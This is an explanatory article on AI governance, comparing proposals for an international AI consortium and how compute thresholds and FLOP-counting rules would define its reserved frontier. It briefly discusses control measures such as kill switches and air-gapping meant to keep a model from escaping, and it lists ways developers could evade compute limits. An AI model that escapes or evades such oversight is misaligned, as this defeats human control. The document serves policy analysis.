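# Where an exclusive international AI consortium's reserved frontier would begin

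## What an exclusive consortium would reserve, and why it needs a boundary

An exclusive international AI consortium is a proposed organisation of states that would hold the sole right to develop artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a set point. Companies, universities and governments outside it could still build and use AI short of that point. No such consortium exists, but researchers have published several designs since 2023, mostly out of concern that competing developers will rush to build systems nobody can control, or that a single company or country will control them alone. A precursor was the American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under one international authority.

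A consortium's reserved frontier is the work that only the consortium may do, and the boundary is the rule that separates this work from permitted outside work. A consortium needs a boundary because no natural point separates "advanced AI" from other AI. A firm that trains a model to read hospital scans uses the same kinds of chips, and much of the same mathematics, as a firm that trains a general-purpose assistant. A developer planning next year's model must know whether the work is reserved, and a foreign inspector must be able to reach the same answer.

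### Two designs for a consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a strict version of an exclusive consortium. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the world's only advanced AI facility, housed at one highly secure site, and its member states would outlaw all training elsewhere above a set amount of computing power. They would require cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to block training runs above that limit on their territory. To keep the ban working as chips get cheaper, they would also track advanced chips and withhold them from states that refuse to join or comply.

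The facility's staff would begin with models about as strong as the largest of 2023 and try to match their abilities using designs they could prove safe. They would move on to stronger models only after succeeding, since speed is not the facility's purpose. Narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would continue outside the facility as before.

Hausenloy and colleagues state the boundary in two ways. Only MAGIC may do research "beyond a defined capability level", and only it may train models above a threshold of computing power. They don't specify the level or the threshold, and the two boundaries may not coincide. They treat computing power as a proxy for capability, and they accept that the proxy will weaken as developers learn to build strong models with less computing power.

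The philosopher William MacAskill, at the research organisation Forethought, proposes a looser design called "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The founding members, the United States and eight of its allies, would own most of the project, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants a lead that large so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments.

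Members would give up frontier training outside the project, and so would non-member countries "in good standing". To qualify, non-members must verifiably have stayed below the limit unless the project gave them permission to exceed it. In return they would receive part of the profits, paid access to some of the models, and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade. The boundary would therefore determine which countries share in the profits as well as which training runs are legal.

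MacAskill's text gives three versions of what members would give up. In the summary, they ban all frontier training outside the project. A later passage narrows the ban to frontier models for AI research and development. Under the draft treaty in the appendix, an outside developer may exceed the limit if the project approves and supervises the run and the model does not gain a meaningful ability to automate AI research. A company would have to close its frontier programme under the first version, but could apply for a licence under the last. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the papers as closer to work in progress than to finished research.

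### What training compute measures

Both designs lean on a count of arithmetic. An AI model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers run the model on vast quantities of data and adjust the parameters to reduce its errors. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, and the total number of FLOP that a developer spends to produce a model's parameters is its training compute. For language models a standard rule of thumb gives a quick estimate:

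training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model performs about six operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition to make its prediction, and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In designs that use only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If 10,000 of them work at 40 per cent of that speed, the run takes a little over 17 days.

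Real models fall in the same range. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Both have open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. Once a developer publishes a model this way, no later rule can recall the copies.

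Training compute matters to regulators because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much as its GPT-2, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Researchers describe this relationship with "scaling laws", though *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the objection that these are patterns in past data rather than laws of nature. Governments can also find, count and withhold compute more easily than ideas or datasets, because it depends on physical chips from a handful of suppliers.

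Developers usually follow the first large training run with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the model in the example takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the compute used to train the model could generate about 30 billion such answers. A developer with enough compute to train a model can therefore run very many copies of it, or let it reason at great length over one problem.

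### Layers of permission

Most plans set more than one boundary. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sketches four layers. AI in the first layer poses negligible risk to global safety and needs no common rules, though each country may add its own. The second layer is monitored, and everyone who develops or uses a system in it needs a licence under shared standards, with requirements such as outside safety evaluations and protection of the model against theft. Riskier systems, in the third layer, are reserved for a joint international laboratory. Nobody, including the laboratory, may build systems in the fourth layer until adequate means of control exist.

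The laboratory has a monopoly on both developing and running such systems, so a company that obtained one of its models would break the rule just by using it.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues define the layers by risk and leave scientists to decide which systems belong in each, with the more cautious estimates prevailing when experts disagree. The reserved frontier could therefore grow or shrink without a change to the treaty. If capabilities advance slowly and control techniques improve, few models would be reserved for the laboratory and the forbidden layer would be empty. If capabilities advance much faster than control techniques, many systems would move into the laboratory, and it would refrain from building the strongest.

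Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) uses amounts of training compute instead. In the account by Scholefield and colleagues, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above one limit, and no one could develop models above a second limit 250 times higher. MAGIC has no comparable upper limit. Its own staff would decide when a lack of proof of safety obliged them to stop, so member states would have to trust their judgment rather than rely on a limit set by treaty.

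### Reserving the frontier or closing it

A limit that applies to everyone, with no joint laboratory, is a different policy from an exclusive consortium. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, drafted a treaty of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid all parties, including its own members, from training AI above a strict limit. Each run in a monitored band below that limit would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. They reject a joint project for now because they think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) pursue human values, and that an international body would know no better than a company. Andrea Miotti, one of the three who proposed MAGIC, has also called for a ban on superintelligence in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent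 AI While We Still Can* (2026).

An outside developer might hardly notice the difference between a ban and an exclusive consortium, since the work is off limits either way. One policy can also follow the other. Scher and colleagues name a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, and such a project could use the same boundary, which inspectors would already know how to police.

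Much of the most detailed drafting on limits and inspections comes from prohibition proposals, but a consortium cannot simply adopt it. A prohibition that starts early enough keeps dangerous models from existing, whereas a consortium would create very strong models on purpose, and a thief who copied one would not need to train anything. *The Closing Window (2026)*, which considers a prohibition based on training compute, says that once catastrophically dangerous systems existed, states would also have to monitor inference, either by detecting forbidden uses or by checking that chips run only approved models.

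Research raises a similar problem. MIRI's draft would restrict work on more efficient training methods for everyone, whereas a consortium's scientists would keep making discoveries. Hausenloy and colleagues, who propose MAGIC, warn that if it found ways to get the same ability from smaller models and the methods leaked, others could apply them to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. They would have MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

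A consortium has one advantage over a universal ban. A secret project that broke the ban could quickly have the strongest AI in the world, while one that broke a consortium's monopoly would first have to catch up with the consortium. How much this advantage matters depends on how far ahead the consortium is and whether it can keep its models from being stolen.

### Five tests for a boundary

A workable boundary must be knowable before training, measurable by rivals, hard to evade, and adjustable, and it must not overburden ordinary AI development. Several of these requirements conflict.

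One argument for settling the matter before training comes from Hausenloy and colleagues, who argue that an audit of the finished system comes too late because a model may gain dangerous abilities during training. States do not wait for someone to build a biological weapon before regulating it. Belfield concedes that a rule about capabilities would be more direct than one about compute, but developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. They plan the number of parameters and tokens before the run.

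A developer's own figures will not satisfy a rival government. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their remedy, again designed for a prohibition, is demanding. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a developer in the monitored band would hand over its code, data and estimated FLOP, and both American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the run. Such checks favour quantities that two hostile parties can count separately, which may not be the quantities that matter most. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds this trade-off in the conditions for relaxing a limit, where unambiguous conditions tend to track the real risk less well. The limit itself probably involves the same trade-off.

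Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the letter of a condition, whatever its intent. Developers facing a boundary will therefore look for ways to get reserved capabilities from permitted work. They might use more efficient methods, split a large training run among small sites, or start with a legal model and improve it. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* identifies this last route as a risk of MacAskill's own preferred rule, since third parties might fine-tune permitted models to give them forbidden capabilities.

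Lowering the limit is the obvious way to counter evasion, but it also catches more harmless work. The strict limit in MIRI's draft is below the training compute of both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, so no one could lawfully train a new general-purpose model with that much compute. MIRI says the draft's technical body could still authorise certain specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. MacAskill objects that the usual blanket reservation of frontier work would also stop AI that helps people forecast, negotiate or make policy. This objection matters in practice because a consortium depends on the cooperation of the industries and countries it excludes.

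Whatever limit the founders choose will go out of date as methods improve, so someone must have the power to change it. In MIRI's draft, a technical body updates the limits, its director can make emergency changes that last up to thirty days without further approval, and the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions. Under Intelsat for AGI, the project itself would set the limit for its would-be competitors. MacAskill requires a two-thirds vote for major decisions, but Forethought's draft treaty does not list changes to the limit among them. If those changes count as ordinary business, the United States could make them alone with its 52 per cent of the vote, and the non-member countries whose good standing depends on the limit would have no vote.

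## Fixed limits on training compute

A fixed limit is a boundary stated as an amount of training compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, which stays the same until someone changes it. Published proposals all use FLOP, but they place the start of the reserved or forbidden range anywhere from 10²³ to 10²⁷, a 10,000-fold difference.

### How a developer would use the limit

A developer can tell whether a fixed limit allows a run before paying for any computing time, by estimating the run's training compute and adding any planned post-training. Plans differ on what else to count. The model in the earlier example needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow it. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to cut the run's compute to about a sixth, for instance by training on 1.6 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, or apply for an exception if the plan offers one. The smaller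 run would probably produce a weaker model.

Where a plan has a monitored band, a run below the limit may still need permission. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is a prohibition and has no consortium, gives the fullest account of how this would work. The developer would have to hand over code and data, agree beforehand on the small changes it may make during training, and use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. A government that discovered a run on its territory above the limits would have to stop and report it.

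### Why proposals count compute

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives four reasons for setting thresholds in FLOP. Training compute rises roughly with capability, developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can check it by monitoring chips, and it tracks the cost of a run. A high limit therefore spares small developers. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about a billion.

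Hausenloy and colleagues add that a compute limit applies to AI of any design, and that cloud providers already track the size of their customers' training runs. They cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips in 2023 to train a leading model.

AI chips depend on a few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An authority that tracked new chips from these factories would know roughly who could carry out a large training run, without relying on developers' declarations.

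In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre concludes that checking a global limit would require the cooperation of only a handful of large companies. This is more plausible for a high limit than a low one, because far more organisations can obtain enough chips for a smaller run. MIRI associates a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with about 100,000 chips and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with about 1,000.

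The main weakness of compute as a measure is that it only indirectly reflects what regulators care about. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The legal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes performance as rising with compute "with occasional surprising leaps". Such leaps are a problem for any limit meant to stop just short of a dangerous ability.

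A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a description does. Scher and colleagues think numerical caps prevent disputes over how each side interprets vaguer language, and they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

### The proposed limits

The MAGIC proposal leaves its threshold open in the main text, but a footnote suggests 10²⁴ FLOP as appropriate for the frontier models of 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) uses the same figure for MAGIC and adds a lower "danger threshold" without giving a number. Between the two thresholds, a company could train a model only after convincing a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Bilge's draft treaty starts the reserved range at 10²³ FLOP and forbids even its joint laboratory to exceed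 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Two plans use thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP but differ on who may do frontier work. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, would license training above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁷, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Aguirre describes it as sending all frontier development through a single international body. Aguirre's own plan, *Keep the Future Human*, has no such body. It would require developers to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP and forbid everyone to exceed 10²⁷. Its total counts all the computation that contributes to a model's answer, including data preparation, according to the appendix. Both plans also cap a system's computing speed, in FLOP/s.

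| Plan | Limit (FLOP) | What happens above it | Consortium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | 10²⁴ | Only MAGIC may train | Yes |
| Miotti and Wasil | No number given | Developer must show evidence of safety | Yes |
| | 10²⁴ | Only MAGIC may train | |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 10²³ | Only the joint laboratory may train | Yes |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Nobody may train | |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²² | Run needs approval and monitoring | No |
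| | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train, apart from authorised exceptions | |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | Developer needs a licence | Yes |
| | 10²⁷ | Prohibited | |
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 10²⁵ | Developer must report the model | No |
| | 10²⁷ | Prohibited | |
| Forethought (Intelsat for AGI) | 10²⁷ | Run needs the project's approval and oversight | Yes |

Plans with a consortium appear at both ends of the range, so deciding to have one does not determine how high the limit should be. The limits differ partly because the plans were written at different times and partly because they have different aims. When Miotti and Wasil proposed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, they described it as around the size of ChatGPT. MIRI wants new models to stay weaker than the best existing ones, whereas Intelsat for AGI would leave most current commercial training alone and reserve the next step for the consortium. The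 European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also use fixed thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, but these trigger extra duties for developers rather than a ban.

### MIRI's reasons for 10²² and 10²⁴

MIRI has published the most detailed argument for specific limits on training compute. MIRI wrote it for a prohibition, but a consortium would have to answer most of the same questions about outside developers.

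MIRI's stated aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. In principle, the compute limit could be set by forecasting how capability grows with compute, but MIRI does not think anyone can do this well enough. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors in guessing text shrink as training compute grows. A forecaster would then have to connect that error rate to an ability that matters, such as doing AI research, but the available tests are poor guides to real-world performance. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data quality, but both are improving fast. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible once a halt had stopped progress in both.

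In the meantime, MIRI argues for caution, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also had reasons to think the danger might be near. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up research inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

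MIRI put the upper limit well below the compute used to train the leading models of the time, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It left part of this margin because it expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time better methods would let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model.

Reaching the lower limit of 10²² FLOP would take 16 H100 chips about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to do it by accident. Scher and colleagues say models of this size have so far appeared harmless. Inspectors would monitor the band above this limit, partly to see whether training methods were improving despite the ban.

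MIRI calls these choices a gamble. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10²² FLOP is too little even with methods developed illegally afterwards. It gave little weight to ease of monitoring, which would have favoured higher limits.

The argument supports a limit well below the frontier better than it supports 10²⁴ in particular. Caution could equally justify 10²³, and MIRI says it is not tied to its figures. The basis for 10²⁴ is that people have trained and used many models at around that scale without a catastrophe. As training methods improve, that experience becomes weaker evidence about new models trained with the same compute.

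### Where existing models fall

Bilge's limit is the strictest boundary for outside developers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the limit, only the joint laboratory could repeat that run today.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP affects many more developers than the handful at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their draft would let people keep using these models and modify them within a lower limit for post-training.

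Models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP show that compute is a weak guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, released six months later, used about a tenth of that compute and is much better than Llama at mathematics. *A Narrow Path* would have required Meta, but not DeepSeek, to get a licence.

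In 2025 Aguirre described 10²⁷ FLOP as more than anyone had yet used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about half that, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year. If that pace has held, the largest runs passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the beginning of 2026 and now use about 4 × 10²⁷.

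This is an extrapolation, and the true figure could be lower if companies have moved computing power from training to inference. Past training compute is also uncertain for closed models. Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some of the models they wanted to compare. Still, the extrapolation suggests that every limit in the table now applies to the leading companies' next models, including the limit in Forethought's draft treaty, which MacAskill published only in January 2026. If the founders kept that limit at 10²⁷, companies would have to seek permission for runs no larger than those they had already completed.

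### The cost of a wrong number

If the limit is too high, outside developers can build the systems that a consortium exists to control. If it is too low, harmless work has to wait or move into the consortium. (Miotti and Wasil attach these dangers the wrong way round, warning that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the limit is "too low". The rest of their argument shows that they mean too lenient.)

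The best argument for starting with a low limit is that a limit set too high is harder to correct than one set too low. If the limit is too low, an authority can raise it after a year, and a company can then train the model it had postponed. But lowering a high limit does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, which is a particular problem if copies have spread.

A low limit on training compute still has serious drawbacks. MIRI itself says that too low a threshold would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". A low limit would also cover many more organisations, because universities and start-ups can afford a million-dollar run, while only a few companies and governments can afford a billion-dollar one. Inspectors would have to watch all of these organisations, and all of them would have a reason to press for a change in the law.

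High limits offer weaker protection. Aguirre concedes that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. Aguirre's plan uses a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on legal liability and safety licensing to deal with dangerous systems below that limit. A consortium that used this cap without those rules would be adopting only part of the plan.

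States have sometimes accepted limits below what they already possessed. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because those governments owned the ships, while most of the leading AI models belong to private companies whose investors expect larger ones.

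### Whether the consortium should be exempt

One objection to letting a consortium exceed the limit is that the arrangement has problems whether the limit is low or high. The limit exists because nobody knows how to build more powerful AI safely, and an AI that escapes human control is just as dangerous whoever built it. If the limit is so low that crossing it is clearly safe, governments will want to cross it for medicine, defence or other projects, and they will have to give up too much to keep it. If it is high enough for governments to tolerate, crossing it may be dangerous even when the consortium does it. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than a rule that requires everyone else to trust one organisation with the danger.

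Unlike a universal ban, a consortium can supply some of what a low compute limit stops outsiders from building. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to start with narrow scientific work, such as medical research, and to share the results with all members. Intelsat for AGI would sell access to its models and license some outside runs. Such benefits make a low limit easier to accept for as long as the consortium has something to offer. But MAGIC would halt development whenever it could not prove its next model safe, so its members might wait years for anything beyond what they could have built themselves.

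The other half of the dilemma assumes that the danger of a training run depends only on its size. Supporters of a consortium can reply that it also depends on how the developer works, and that a consortium would offer better security, a slower pace and a single developer whom governments can hold to account.

For security, MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and subject them to strict background checks. A company in a race has little reason to accept these burdens. The measures would reduce theft and accidental leaks and make it harder for a model to escape. They would not make the model more trustworthy, and the isolation would weaken once member states began to use the model. An international staff also creates risks. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that broad participation may conflict with security, and MacAskill lists the larger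 number of actors as a drawback of an international project compared with an American one.

A slower pace would help more, if the consortium kept to it. Safer designs tend to be less capable for the same effort, so competing firms have a reason to drop them, while a monopoly can accept the lower capability. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, however, a lack of substantial evidence that such designs exist. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months while AI was improving very rapidly could be "hugely valuable". But Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe may take decades, in which case a few months would achieve little.

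Not every consortium is slow. MacAskill expects Intelsat for AGI's much larger training runs to accelerate AI development, and he accepts this in exchange for more control over when to stop. The reply therefore applies to MAGIC but only partly to Intelsat for AGI.

A single developer would be easier to oversee than several rival ones. Miotti and Wasil want governments to have a "kill switch" for halting AI development and to practise using it every few months. Intelsat for AGI would give the leaders of every founding member access to switches in its data centres. If technically possible, it would also encrypt its models so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. No private company offers foreign governments that much power over its work. But a switch is useful only if someone notices a problem in time. MacAskill also warns that a centralised project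 could abuse its power and that a bureaucratic one could lose control of its AI through incompetence. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories to preserve a variety of approaches, though this would weaken security somewhat.

These replies show that it matters who builds the system. They are most convincing for models somewhat stronger than existing ones, where a careful developer with time to spare could find faults that a hurried one would miss. They fail for a system that nobody could control, because the only protection is not to build it. Scher and colleagues fear this case, and an exemption with no upper limit would permit such a system.

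A consortium that takes the objection seriously therefore needs a stopping rule for itself. Bilge's second limit, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is one, but it is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, so a laboratory that obeyed it could not train models as large as those companies had already built by 2025. MAGIC's requirement for proof of safety sets no number and so avoids this problem, but it leaves the decision to the staff.

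## What counts toward a training total

A limit in FLOP needs a counting rule that specifies which operations to include. Developers usually train a model in several stages, often on text generated by other models, and they discard much of what they try. Depending on how much of this work counts, the same model can be below a limit or several times above it.

Four sets of rules are detailed enough to compare. MIRI's draft prohibition and Anthony Aguirre's accounting method in *Keep the Future Human* come from plans that don't include a consortium. The other two, European and Californian law, use the training total only to decide which developers have extra duties, so a counting error matters less there than it would under a ban.

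### The rules in European and Californian law

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, a developer checks whether a model reaches the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by adding up all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The developer can use the six-operations rule of thumb or multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent in the developer's best judgment.

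The guidelines date from July 2025, and the Commission can amend or withdraw them. The EU amended the AI Act itself in July 2026, but none of the changes listed in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects how compute is counted. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much shorter rule. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The law does not mention synthetic data (training material that an AI model produced) or failed runs.

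The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still treats the choice of which companies to cover as an open implementation question.

### Number formats and repeated work

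A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. If a rule converted everything to 16-bit equivalents, an 8-bit operation would count as half an operation. A developer could then halve a run's official total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, while training the same number of parameters on the same number of tokens.

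Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. They give no conversion formula, but their measure of chip capacity multiplies operations by bits. On that basis, 10²⁴ 8-bit operations count as 10²⁴, and 10²⁴ 32-bit operations count as 2 × 10²⁴. The Commission counts every operation equally, so its total would be 10²⁴ in both cases. California counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so developers can't escape the limit by using whole-number arithmetic.

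An inspector who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, also needs to know the number format to estimate the training total. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. At the chip's 16-bit speed and 50 per cent utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. In 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the limit.

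Recalculation causes a smaller discrepancy. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them raises the work from about six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission doesn't count this extra third, but an inspector measuring chip activity would see it.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything the hardware does for a project, with a few exceptions, because developers will move work into any exempt category. It criticises the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for leaving out recalculation and abandoned branches of development.

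### Failed runs, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Developers test settings on small models, abandon runs that go wrong, and sometimes train several versions and keep the best. Casper and colleagues would count all of these. The Commission excludes evaluations and experiments that help only through what people learn from them. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including large-scale searches for good settings if they update parameters. An abandoned run is therefore itself subject to the limit, but the draft does not require developers to add it to the total for the next attempt.

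If failed runs counted, a hardware fault could push a lawful project over the limit, because developers can plan the size of a run but not the number of failures. If they did not count, a company could train 20 models, each just below the limit, keep the best one, and learn a great deal about how to build the next. Counting failures therefore makes more sense if the limit is meant to slow an organisation's progress than if it is meant only to restrict the strength of each model.

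Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the limit doesn't discourage such work. They would require a justification that auditors can check, because developers may label work as safety work when it also makes a model more capable.

Reinforcement learning counts under all four sets of rules. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the successful ones. A rule that covered only the adjustments would leave out the compute used to generate the attempts. That compute should count under the Commission's rule, since the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities, but the Commission expressly excludes the compute used to train a separate grading model.

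A developer can also save successful attempts and later fine-tune a model on them as synthetic data. Scher and colleagues list data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but they don't include it in their definition of a training run. Read literally, the definition covers an attempt generated during reinforcement learning but not an identical one generated the week before. Their inspectors could still object, because they would see the code and data for every run above 10²² FLOP and allow only approved techniques. But they would have to rely on their judgment of the method, since the total would look lawful.

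The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could exploit this exception by publishing a data set before training on it.

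Casper and colleagues describe a similar trick with models. They would exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others, but a company could publish its own half-finished model and then claim the exemption for it. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

### Merged models and successive runs

Developers can combine models by averaging their parameters, which takes very little compute. The Commission's rule requires them to add up the compute used to train the models they combine. MIRI's definition probably doesn't cover the averaging itself, because averaging involves no search or learning. California's phrase "other material modifications" might cover it, but the law does not specify whether the totals of all the original models count.

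A series of short runs raises the same problem. The Commission and California carry the total forward from one run to the next. MIRI's draft limits each post-training run to 10²³ FLOP but has no provision for adding successive runs together. Twenty runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP could each comply while using 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, nearly twice the limit for a new model. Each of these runs would need approval, so inspectors could refuse the series, but they would not see runs below 10²² FLOP. Applying the limit to the model's cumulative total would close this gap.

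### Aguirre's recursive count

Aguirre's method follows the causes of a model's output back through other models. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set it out as a "compute causal graph", which works as follows:

1. Take an output of the model and find every computation whose result could have changed it. These include running the model, training it and preparing its data.
2. If a connection is uncertain, include the computation unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.
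3. If another AI model produced any of the data, trace that model's output in the same way, back through its own training and data.
4. Stop following a branch where a person made a significant change to the input.
5. Add up the operations.

The total for a trained network is the compute used to train it. For a particular answer, the total also includes the compute used to run the model, and Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP applies to this larger total.

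The method gives the usual figure for training compute for a single network trained on human-created data. For a fine-tuned model, a developer adds up the compute used to train the original model, fine-tune it and prepare the new data. The method also includes compute that narrower rules let developers leave out. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million to develop, but Casper and colleagues point out that this excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model used to help train it.

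The treatment of human decisions is harder to defend. Trials that someone discards "on the basis of human judgment" do not count. But if a program chose the best of 50 trials, any of them could have changed the result, so all 50 would seem to count. A company could reduce its total by having an employee make the final choice. It could also pay people to edit synthetic text and argue that their changes were significant enough to end the trace. Aguirre does not define a significant change, so an authority using this method would have to define one.

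### One model under three rules

Suppose an outside developer faces a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and uses 16-bit arithmetic throughout. Its new model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In a large reinforcement-learning stage, the model generates 3 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on them. This adds 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token for generating and six for training. A program checks the answers, so there is no grading model to count.

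One trillion of the original 10 trillion training tokens are synthetic. The developer's older model, with 500 billion parameters, generated 4 trillion tokens, and a program selected the best quarter. Generating all 4 trillion took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the older model on 10 trillion tokens of human writing had taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

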